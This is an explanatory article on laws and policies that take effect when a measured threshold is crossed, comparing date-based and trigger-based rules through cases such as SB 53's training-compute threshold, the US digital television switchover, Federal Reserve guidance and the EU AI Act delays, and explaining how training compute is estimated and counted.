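# Laws and Company Policies Triggered by Measured Thresholds Instead of Dates

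## What a measured trigger is and what it consists of

A measured trigger is a provision in a law or company policy that takes effect, tightens or lapses when a measured quantity crosses a stated value, called the threshold. Most provisions instead take effect on a date written into the text. Regulators of banks, medicines and car exhausts have long used measured triggers. Since 2023, measured triggers have also spread through the rules for artificial intelligence (AI), a technology whose speed of progress nobody can forecast with much confidence. In AI rules, the quantity may be the computing power used to build a model, the model's score on a test, or the number of recorded accidents.

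California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in September 2025. An earlier draft, included in the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2030. Legislators removed that clause before passage. In the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, the central clause uses a measured threshold instead of a date. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. (This total is usually called training compute and measured in FLOP, for floating-point operations.) The law places duties on anyone who trains such a model, in whatever year that happens, if it happens at all.

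The 2030 clause depends on a guess about when audits will become worth their cost. If AI advances faster than expected, the audits come too late, and if it stalls, firms pay for audits of harmless products. The 10^26 clause doesn't require a forecast of the timing, but it relies on training compute continuing to rise and fall with the danger, and on somebody counting it correctly.

### The parts of a trigger

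A complete trigger has seven parts. If the drafter leaves one out, a court, an official or the regulated firm will fill it in later. The table shows how SB 53 handles each part.

| Part | What the drafter must settle | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | What to count | Operations in the original training run, plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes |
| Threshold | The value at which the provision acts | More than 10^26 operations |
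| Measurer | Who counts, and who can check | In practice, the developer |
| Automatic or discretionary action | Whether the crossing is enough, or an official must also decide | Automatic |
| Consequence | What must then happen | The developer publishes a report on each new frontier model and tells the state about critical safety incidents |
| Delay | How long after the crossing the duty bites | The report is due by the day of release; incident reports are due within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
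| Revision and release | Who can change the number, and how the duty ends | A state department recommends changes to the Legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027; the definition has no release rule |

The quantity a trigger measures limits what consequences the trigger can have. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that different quantities become knowable at different times. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, because it needs the figure for its budget. Test results are available only once the model exists, and the number of users only after release. A trigger based on the number of users therefore cannot govern how the developer chose its training data, because the developer finished that work long before release.

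The same report warns that a rule may do very little if the regulated firm alone decides whether it is covered. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI law in New York that met with widespread "null compliance". SB 53 only partly addresses this problem, by requiring the department that reviews its definitions each year to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

Automatic action is fast and leaves little room for lobbying, but it depends only on the measured number. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, a former researcher at a leading AI company described red lines (thresholds that set off a large response from developers or governments) as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Officials with discretion can weigh the circumstances, but they can also choose to do nothing.

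Most AI triggers so far impose duties, and triggers that lift them get less attention than they deserve. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in May 2024) calls for policies that work in both directions, with strict requirements taking effect automatically if AI advances rapidly and relaxing if progress slows. The direction matters most when data are missing. Without a measurement, a trigger that imposes a duty leaves the firm free of it, so the firm has a reason to measure slowly. If the duty instead applies until the firm produces the evidence that lifts it, the firm has a reason to measure quickly.

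Triggers also differ in whether they determine who is covered or require someone to act. American businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties, but that cutoff isn't meant to mark the point where a firm becomes dangerous. Similarly, the 10^26 figure in SB 53 determines which developers must report and is not a judgment about any model. Other triggers require an immediate response, such as halting a release or tightening security. A drafter can accept a rough measure for coverage, where a mistake affects only some paperwork, but a rough measure is much harder to defend when a mistake stops a product or lets a dangerous one through.

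### False alarms, misses and proxies

A trigger can fail by acting when the danger is absent, which is a false alarm, or by not acting when the danger is present, which is a miss. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Only a better measurement reduces both at once. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an early proposal from a non-profit that tests AI models, called for tests that give early warning without constant false alarms, and acknowledged that nobody could be sure of building them. One interviewee in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* worried that red lines set too early "could handicap beneficial development". But missing a danger such as a biological weapon may cause harm that is impossible to undo.

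Both errors become more likely when the drafter has to use a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure. Training compute is a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself a proxy for the harm it might cause. Bommasani and colleagues observe that compute has limited power to predict risk, partly because it leaves out how people distribute and use the model. A proxy can also become less accurate over time. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training algorithms improve by a factor of 2.5 a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 4 × 10^25 in a year and 1.6 × 10^25 the year after, so a fixed threshold will be further each year above the compute needed to produce the danger it was meant to mark. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the existing compute thresholds also leave out inference, the computing that a model does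 each time somebody uses it.

Rules use a proxy because the danger itself usually can't be measured directly. Another of the interviewed researchers said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk that worries people. A drafter can choose how concrete to make the rule but cannot avoid this tradeoff.

Using a proxy as a trigger may also make it less reliable. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. For example, training compute may track a model's ability well while developers care only about building good models. Once a legal duty depends on the amount of compute, some developers have a reason to reach the same ability with less counted compute.

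Gaming means changing the measured quantity, or the thing measured, to avoid a trigger without reducing the danger. Suppose a developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP cuts it to 9.9 × 10^25 and makes up the lost performance by letting the model compute for longer on each question. The developer then avoids the duty with a model as capable as the one it first planned. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which borrows from bank regulation, argues that fixed thresholds encourage this and that developers would find it harder to time their releases around a moving threshold.

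Mismeasurement is unintended error. Suppose an agency must act if at least 20 incidents occur in a month. In March there are 24, but nine of the reports don't arrive until May, so the agency counts only 15 in April and does nothing. Every hospital and company involved may have been honest. Audits and penalties deter cheating, but they don't fix late reports, which require a faster filing system.

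Fixed dates can limit the damage from a faulty trigger. A backstop date is a date on which a provision takes effect even if its trigger has not been met. California could have combined its compute threshold and its date this way, requiring audits once a developer's model passed 10^26 FLOP or on 1 January 2030, whichever came first. If the FLOP count had failed, through gaming or by accident, the audits would still have begun in 2030. A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, so a duty based on a bad proxy does not continue indefinitely just because nobody repeals it.

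### If-then commitments

The idea entered AI policy mainly through promises by companies. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if they are not ready. Its worked example is a model that can advise a would-be attacker on making a weapon of mass destruction. The "if" is met when the model's advice would give a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent, to an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The "then" is that users must be reliably unable to extract such advice, and that terrorists must be highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights, the stored numbers that make it work. Since no one can actually test whether such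 an attacker would succeed, testers use easier tasks, and Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by acting when the tests show that the model is close to having the capability.

He had helped METR develop the approach in 2023, and credits the term to another paper. METR published its version in September of that year, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted the first such company policy the same month. Part of the appeal was that people who disagreed about when dangerous models would arrive could sign the same text, because it would require little beyond testing until they did. Bengio and colleagues called on the major companies to make "if-then" commitments to use until regulation was ready. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have followed Anthropic with similar frameworks.

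These commitments fit the definition of a measured trigger only loosely. Most of the company frameworks that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists describe their capability levels in words, so someone must judge whether a model has reached them. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its pre-set levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and in February 2026 it replaced many of its hard commitments with public goals. Karnofsky had also warned that such commitments do not suit every danger, because when harm builds up through many small incidents, no single capability can serve as the trigger.

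### A worked example

Suppose a danger arrives when some quantity reaches 100. It is now at 10, and experts agree only that its doubling time is between 6 and 18 months. Going from 10 to 100 takes log2(10), or about 3.32, doublings, so the danger arrives in about 20 months at the fastest rate and about 60 months at the slowest.

If a legislature prepares for the fast case by setting the date at month 20, the law may take effect 40 months too early, while a date of month 60 may be 40 months too late. Month 40 may still be wrong by 20 months in either direction, and exponential growth can produce a large change in that time, as the third column below shows. The last column assumes a trigger at 100 instead of a date, with nine months for measuring, reporting and notice before the duty takes effect.

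| Doubling time | Danger arrives | Quantity when a duty dated month 40 begins | Quantity when a duty triggered at 100 begins, nine months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Month 20 | about 1,000 | about 280 |
| 12 months | Month 40 | about 100 | about 170 |
| 18 months | Month 60 | about 47 | about 140 |

The fast row is plausible because, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million over 13 years.

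With no delay and a perfect gauge, the trigger would act at exactly 100 in every row, whatever the growth rate. A gauge that shows half the true value makes the trigger one doubling late, which means 6 months in the fast case and 18 in the slow one. Because of the delay, the drafter must also lower the threshold to about 35 to have the duty in force by the time the quantity reaches 100, even in the fast case. If growth then turns out to be slow, the duty begins 18 months before it is needed. So the drafter still has to forecast growth, but for the nine months after the crossing instead of the next five years.

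## Choosing between a date, a measured trigger and both

When a law or policy sets a date, everyone affected knows when to be ready. A manufacturer can schedule a redesign, a ministry can hire inspectors, and a judge can check a calendar to settle whether a duty has begun. Nobody has to collect data or argue over whose data to believe. A date also gets many separate parties ready at the same time, which matters when each would otherwise wait for the rest.

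A measured trigger requires much less forecasting from lawmakers than a date does, and its timing adjusts as conditions change, without a new vote. But planners have to monitor the measurement and guess when it will cross the threshold, and anyone who would lose out when it does has a reason to dispute the measurement.

Both arguments depend on lawmakers leaving the provision alone, but in the four cases below, lawmakers moved dates about as readily as they dropped triggers. They may have dropped a trigger because it measured the wrong thing, or just because enough of them disliked it, so its removal doesn't prove that it failed.

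### The end of analog television

In 1997 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave some 1,600 television stations a second channel for digital broadcasts, free of charge, while they kept their analog one. Once viewers had digital equipment, stations were supposed to hand back the analog channels, according to a 2008 overview by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. The government would then auction some of those channels to wireless companies and give others to police and fire services.

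The Balanced Budget Act of 1997 set the handover for 31 December 2006 but required the FCC to grant extensions in any local market that met one of three conditions. The main condition was that 15 percent or more of households had neither a multichannel digital service nor a digital set or converter. An extension on that ground could last until more than 85 percent of the market's households had at least one of these, and the law set no later deadline.

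Progress toward 85 percent was slow, partly because the groups involved were waiting for one another. Cable companies hesitated to carry digital channels until more customers owned the equipment. Digital sets were expensive, still averaging $819 in 2007. About three-quarters of the 1,240 full-power commercial stations missed the May 2002 deadline for building their digital facilities, and the FCC granted 772 of the 843 extensions they requested. The stations had little reason to hurry, because they kept both channels below 85 percent.

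In 2004 the FCC's Media Bureau, then headed by Kenneth Ferree, circulated a plan to move the handover to 2009 and change which homes counted toward the 85 percent threshold. Cable and satellite homes would count even if their provider converted the digital signal so they could watch it on an old analog set. About 85 percent of households already had cable or satellite, according to Internet News' *DTV Transition Date Set*, a trade press report, so the new count could have brought much of the country to the threshold without anyone buying a digital television. Broadcasters objected that the plan would remove the incentive to buy one. They also pointed out that homes relying on an aerial, many of them poor, would lose their picture unless they paid for new equipment.

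Public safety agencies and wireless companies pushed for a fixed date, but the strongest pressure came from the people writing the federal budget. *Spectrum Auctions and Deficit Reduction* (Moore and Kruger, 2005) reported an informal Congressional Budget Office estimate that the auctions would raise $10 billion. Internet News gave a range of $10 billion to $20 billion and attributed the bill to Republican leaders' demands for money to reduce the deficit. Bidders pay more for a channel when they know the day they will get it, so leaving the handover date open reduced what the Treasury could raise.

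The threshold had also protected viewers less than it seemed to. The lawmaker who opened a 2005 hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives complained that existing law did nothing for the 15 percent of households that relied on an aerial, whose sets could go dark at the end of the transition. The Deficit Reduction Act, signed in February 2006, set the switchover for 17 February 2009 and provided up to $1.5 billion, much of it to subsidize converter boxes. Congress had studied Berlin, which switched over in 2003. Federal auditors credited Berlin's success to consumer education, subsidies for poor households and a near-term date that everybody knew.

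The main auction, in early 2008, raised about $19 billion. The converter program reached its spending limit in January 2009, with roughly 6 million homes still not ready, and the incoming Obama administration asked for more time. Congress then delayed the fixed date as well, by 115 days to 12 June 2009, and added up to $650 million for the program. The auction winners were waiting for their channels, which presumably helped keep the delay short.

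This trigger was inconvenient, and it also failed. It measured how ready people were, which depended on whether they expected the switch to happen. The fixed date and the subsidies changed that expectation, and the number of unready homes fell from roughly 6 million in January 2009 to fewer than 3 million by the June switch.

### The Federal Reserve's promise on interest rates

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had cut its main interest rate almost to zero by the end of 2008. It could still encourage borrowing by promising to keep the rate there. In August 2011 its rate-setting committee said it expected to do so "at least through mid-2013". In January 2012 it moved the date to late 2014, and in September 2012 to mid-2015.

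Each new date was hard to interpret because investors could take a later one as extra help for the economy or as a sign that the committee had become more pessimistic, two readings that call for opposite reactions. The date also stayed the same when the economy improved or worsened, until the committee met and chose another. Charles Evans, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, had argued since 2011 for a promise tied to economic results, with unemployment of around 7 percent as one possible threshold.

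The committee adopted a version of this in December 2012. It promised to hold the rate near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5 percent, inflation one to two years ahead was projected at no more than 2.5 percent, and the public's longer-term inflation expectations remained stable. Unemployment was then 7.7 percent. Ben Bernanke, the chairman, stressed that reaching one of these figures would not automatically raise the rate. The promise would lapse, and the committee would go back to deciding meeting by meeting.

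The committee had described the thresholds as consistent with its earlier guidance of mid-2015, but unemployment fell much faster than that guidance implied, to 6.7 percent by February 2014. Some of the fall reflected people leaving the workforce, as the share of adults working or looking for work went from 63.6 to 63.0 percent over the same period. Inflation was about 1 percent, half the committee's goal. Most officials didn't think the job market was healthy, even though unemployment was about to cross the threshold meant to signal that it was.

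In December 2013, Federal Reserve policymakers added to their guidance that the interest rate would probably stay near zero "well past the time" unemployment fell below 6.5 percent. In March 2014 they dropped the number and said they would consider a wide range of information. One member, Narayana Kocherlakota, dissented, arguing that the new wording weakened the commitment to bring inflation back up to 2 percent and created uncertainty about policy. Unemployment fell below 6.5 percent in April 2014. Policymakers first raised the rate some 20 months later, in December 2015, when unemployment was 5 percent.

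The committee wanted both changes, and neither needed a vote in Congress. The harm from them is hard to separate from everything else that moved markets. Short-term interest rates rose on the day the committee dropped the threshold, but Janet Yellen, the new chair, also suggested that day that the first rate increase might come about six months after the bank stopped buying bonds.

The unemployment figure was reliable and prompt, but it failed as a proxy for the health of the job market because the relation between the two changed within 15 months. This did little damage because crossing the threshold would only have ended the committee's promise not to raise rates. If the rule had required an increase at 6.5 percent, the committee would have had to either raise rates in 2014, when inflation was at half its goal, or break the rule.

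### The clean electricity tax credits

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 created tax credits for new power plants that emit no greenhouse gases. The credits were to phase out after 2032 or after the year in which the Treasury Secretary determined that emissions from US electricity production had fallen to 25 percent of their 2022 level, whichever came later. Plants that began construction in the following year would still get the full credit. Those begun a year later would get 75 percent, those begun the year after that would get 50 percent, and any begun later would get nothing.

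The date in this formula set the earliest that support could begin to shrink, with no deadline for when it had to. If emissions had fallen steadily by 10 percent a year, they would have reached the threshold around 2035, but at 4 percent a year it would have taken until about 2056. By 2024 emissions had fallen by less than a tenth.

The credits were sensibly designed to keep paying until their goal was met. But this meant they would last longest, and probably cost most, if they worked badly. No budget office could say with confidence when the spending would end.

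President Trump and the Republican majority in Congress wanted to end the credits, partly because they opposed subsidies for wind and solar power and partly because they needed savings to offset tax cuts. The tax law of July 2025, which passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50, requires wind and solar plants to enter service by the end of 2027 to qualify, unless construction began by 4 July 2026. Projects using other technologies, such as nuclear and geothermal power, get the full credit if they start by the end of 2033, a reduced credit if they start in 2034 or 2035, and none after that. The law removed the emissions test for these projects too.

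Developers who had planned wind and solar projects for the 2030s lost the support they had counted on, and those with projects nearly ready had a strong reason to start construction before July 2026. The change is not evidence of whether the trigger would have worked, since the trigger could not have taken effect before the end of 2032. Congress removed it for political and fiscal reasons. The open-ended cost did make it an easier target, though Congress might well have done the same in 2025 to a credit with a firm 2032 end date.

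### The AI Act's high-risk duties

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These are either systems for listed uses, such as hiring, education and law enforcement, or AI in products that already have safety laws, such as medical devices. Providers must meet requirements on data, documentation and human oversight, and they were counting on harmonized standards, technical documents that explain how to comply. The standards were late, and so were many national authorities.

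The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (November 2025) would have replaced the original dates with a trigger and two backstop dates. The final law dropped the trigger and kept the two backstop dates.

| | Original Act | Commission's proposal | Law adopted in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after the Commission confirms that support is ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
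| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after that decision, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

The proposed trigger was only loosely a measured one because it set no numerical threshold. The Commission would have decided whether enough support existed, and that support "may include" standards, common specifications and guidelines. Since the Commission writes the guidelines, it would have been partly judging its own work.

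Business groups disagreed about when the duties should start, according to Niestadt (2026) in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing by the Parliament's research service. SME United, which represents small firms, wanted the duties to wait for standards and guidance. Two telecoms associations asked for a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, preferred fixed deadlines and named the two dates that later became law. The consumer organization BEUC was concerned about the delay itself, and many citizens and campaign groups who answered the Commission's consultation saw no need for it.

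In March 2026 the European Parliament voted for fixed dates rather than a trigger by 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions. Its press release *Artificial Intelligence Act* gives the reason as "predictability and legal certainty". The national governments had taken the same position earlier that month, and *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, describes a shared concern that nobody would know when the rules took effect. The trigger could also have made the duties apply earlier. The CADE Project's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* pointed out that the Commission could have declared the support ready early and left companies with six months to comply.

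The official text is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to its recitals, the numbered reasons at the front of an EU law, standards and national authorities were late, which threatened to raise the cost of compliance so much that the old date was no longer justified. The recitals also give legal certainty and avoiding further delays as reasons for the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have applied.

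Lawmakers gave up less than the argument over certainty suggests, because the adopted dates match the proposed backstops and removing the trigger took away only the chance of an earlier start. For the listed uses, an earlier start would have required the Commission to confirm readiness before 2 June 2027, about ten months after the law took effect. The standards were already late, so the Commission might not have done that in time.

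Niestadt reports the Commission's estimate that the new timetable saves businesses between €68 million and €204 million. There is no matching figure for the people the duties were meant to protect. The Commission made no impact assessment because it considered its amendments "technical in nature". The delay has a lasting effect because a system already on the market when the duties begin stays exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A hiring tool launched in 2027 can therefore stay exempt for years, whereas under the old date the rules would have covered it from launch.

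The fixed dates also shift the risk of late standards onto companies. Under the trigger, companies would have had at least six months after the Commission's decision before the duties began, unless the backstop came first. Now the duties for listed uses begin on 2 December 2027 whether or not the standards exist, and the Commission's guidance on monitoring products after sale is due only three months earlier, on 2 September. If the standards slip again, another request for delay is likely.

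Before the vote, industry presented the delay as a way to make room for larger changes. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) called for removing the "artificial time pressure" on the debate so that lawmakers could examine whether the Act works in practice. After the vote, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) concluded in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were more cosmetic than real and that the EU had only given itself more time.

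The original date failed because lawmakers in 2024 wrongly guessed when the standards would be ready. The trigger that would have replaced it never operated, because Parliament and the governments rejected it as unpredictable. That is a fair objection to a test with no number in it, but a weaker one to a published threshold. The delay left in place the same Act's compute threshold for the largest general-purpose models.

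### Conditions that favor each design

These cases are a skewed sample, because each is a provision that somebody changed. A trigger that worked without problems for 20 years would not appear among them. The cases are better evidence of what goes wrong with triggers than of how often it happens.

A date is the better choice when the trigger would measure the readiness of the people whose behavior the law is meant to change. Television stations, cable companies and viewers waited for the law to take effect before getting ready, but its trigger could not be met until they were ready. A duty that begins only when industry has written its own standards could stall in the same way. A date also suits a provision tied to a budget or a sale, or one whose trigger nobody trustworthy can measure. Lawmakers will probably have to move the date unless there is enough money and staff to meet it, as the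 converter boxes and the missing European standards both show.

A measured trigger is worth the trouble when forecasts differ by years, a mistake in timing would do real harm, and those who gain from delay cannot keep the measure from reaching the threshold. Unemployment met the last condition well, but training compute meets it poorly because developers decide how large a training run to make. That control also largely answers the objection that triggers make planning difficult, since a developer budgeting for 10^26 operations knows months ahead that it will cross the threshold. It doesn't have to guess what the rest of the market will do, as television stations did.

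If the only available proxy is rough, a drafter can still use it as the Federal Reserve did, by letting officials decide what to do once the threshold is crossed.

A trigger with a backstop date suits a duty whose timing is uncertain but which must eventually take effect. The 1997 television law had no such limit, and Congress had to pass another law to add one. The backstop has to be late enough for the trigger to make a difference. In the earlier example, where a danger arrives somewhere between month 20 and month 60, a backstop at month 60 leaves 40 months in which the trigger could be met first. A backstop at month 22 is almost the same as a fixed date, with the added expense of measuring. The European proposal came close to this, which may be why its trigger had so few defenders.

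When a benefit is meant to end, a backstop date limits total spending. If the 2022 clean electricity credits had been set to phase out in 2040 or when power-sector emissions fell to 25 percent of their 2022 level, whichever came first, Congress could at least have estimated their maximum cost.

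## Measuring training compute

Legislators who set numerical thresholds in AI laws have mostly chosen training compute. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, was the first measure to use it, according to the law journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since enacted compute thresholds.

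### Why lawmakers chose compute

Before a training run starts, developers know roughly how much compute it will use, and this single number is easy to calculate. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) adds that a company renting out the chips could confirm the figure without learning the developer's secrets. A high threshold also spares universities and small firms, because a run large enough to cross it costs many millions of dollars.

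The link between compute and danger comes from scaling laws. Researchers found that a model's loss, its error in predicting unseen text, falls smoothly as training compute rises. Practical abilities also improve, but less predictably. Small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly add or multiply, but the ability appeared quite suddenly at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute.

There was a good argument for measuring training compute in 2023, when developers were building better models largely by training bigger ones. A threshold set just above the compute used for the largest existing models, as 10^26 operations then was, would apply to the next generation before anyone knew what those models could do.

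### Estimating the number

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

Training compute in FLOP, C, is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) on which the developer trains it. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to process it, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

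Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the European threshold of 10^25 and well under the American one of 10^26.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 five months later. This is a sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters for any one token. It has 671 billion in total but only 37 billion are active at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

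6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The training compute for DeepSeek's model was a third of the European threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model far over the threshold, so any guidance that relies on the formula has to specify active parameters. DeepSeek reported that its model beat Llama 3.1 405B on most of the tests it ran, with less than a tenth of the compute.

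Outsiders rarely know how many parameters a model has or how many tokens it was trained on, so they often estimate compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by each chip's speed, the length of the run and the share of the chips' capacity that the run uses. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses this method to estimate that Anthropic's Claude Mythos took 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP to train, assuming that about 200,000 of Nvidia's newer H100 chips ran for three months at 40 percent of capacity. At that rate, the chips would pass 10^26 FLOP in about a week.

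An outsider estimating a model's training compute has to guess every input, including the format in which the chips store numbers. An H100 can do roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The American laws count all operations equally, so guessing the wrong format makes the estimate wrong by a factor of about two.

There was no standard way to measure training compute when Heim and Koessler wrote. They thought the exact method mattered little because the totals were growing so fast that a small error would soon be irrelevant. That is reasonable for a model far from the threshold, but if a model's training compute is 8 × 10^25 operations by one method and 1.1 × 10^26 by another, the choice of method determines whether its developer has any duties under a 10^26 threshold.

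### What the laws require

The table compares the four laws and the revoked order. In California, a developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Measure | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Duties after crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP; the provider can contest the result | In force | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model against theft |
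| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | In force | All developers: a transparency report on each new model, and incident reports. Large developers: also a published safety framework and summaries of the risks from internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | All developers: a transparency report by the day of release. Large developers: also a safety framework. Incident reports within 72 hours |
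| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start 1 January 2028 | Much as in California, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Revoked in January 2025 | Tell the federal government about planned and current training, report how the model's weights are protected, share the results of safety tests |

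New York's original act also required that the compute cost more than $100 million, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that legislators replaced this with California's definition of a covered model. DLA Piper (2026) finds the California, New York and Illinois laws very similar in scope and substance, apart from the Illinois audits. The timing of those audits depends on both a measured trigger and a date. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a developer's first audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

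California's revenue test separates companies that can afford a compliance department from those that cannot. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a developer that crosses only the compute threshold must produce a high-level transparency report, while one that also meets the revenue threshold must write and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law doesn't prescribe what safeguards the framework must contain. The maximum fine, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, is $1 million, which is small for a company with half a billion dollars in revenue.

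European law sets a lower compute threshold than SB 53 and attaches more demanding duties to it, but the threshold can be overridden in individual cases. A model that crosses 10^25 is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. Its provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model, exceptionally, does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of users. Neither step requires a new law. Under SB 53, a model at 9 × 10^25 is outside the definition whatever it can do, and only the Legislature can change that.

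### What goes into the count

The formula covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model in other ways, and each law must specify which of these count toward training compute.

Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller, selected set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards successful attempts. SB 53 counts the compute used for both, as the definition quoted in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* shows. The AI Act's Recital 111 also counts cumulative compute, up to the model's deployment.

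Heim and Koessler thought it was a mistake to count fine-tuning compute. In 2024, fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, and at most about 14 percent in the large models they knew of, so including it barely changed the total. Other companies also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and measuring each round would be impractical. The scaling laws that justify counting compute describe only pretraining.

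But the same paper cites estimates that improvements after pretraining can match the effect of a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3, a later model trained to reason at length. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A rule based only on pretraining would have provided little basis for treating the two models differently.

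A compute threshold that left out reinforcement learning would also encourage developers to shift their effort to it. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on common limits tied partly to pretraining loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the exchange of data but pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. California and the EU were therefore right to count both stages in their compute thresholds. Developers then have to keep records of every stage, because the simple formula no longer gives the total.

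Synthetic data is text that one model writes to train another. Suppose a developer uses a model with 400 billion active parameters to write 5 trillion tokens. Writing takes only the first two of the six operations per parameter, so it uses 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12), or 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a model with 37 billion active parameters on that text takes another 1.1 × 10^24. Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation, so the European total is 5.1 × 10^24. The Californian definition doesn't mention it, so a developer there could argue that the total is 1.1 × 10^24.

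This example is also a case of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one to give it similar abilities. The larger model may have taken 10^26 FLOP to train, but neither the Californian definition nor Recital 111 lists that earlier training as part of the smaller model's total. New York's original act, as A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes it, also covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. New York dropped that clause when it adopted California's definition, making the law easier to apply across state lines but also easier to avoid.

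When one company modifies another's model, legislators have to decide whose compute to count. California's SB 53 covers a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Suppose Firm A trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes its weights, and Firm B adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The improved model took 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP to train, but neither firm used 10^26 itself, so neither is a frontier developer under SB 53. In New York, companies that only use, host or build applications on other firms' models are also exempt, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

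Other drafters have tried to set a threshold for modifications. SB 1047, the broader Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have treated a covered model as a new one after more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines make a firm that modifies a model responsible as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Firm B used 22 percent, so it would not become the provider under the guidelines. Firm A would already have European duties for the original model, since 9 × 10^25 FLOP is far above the threshold there.

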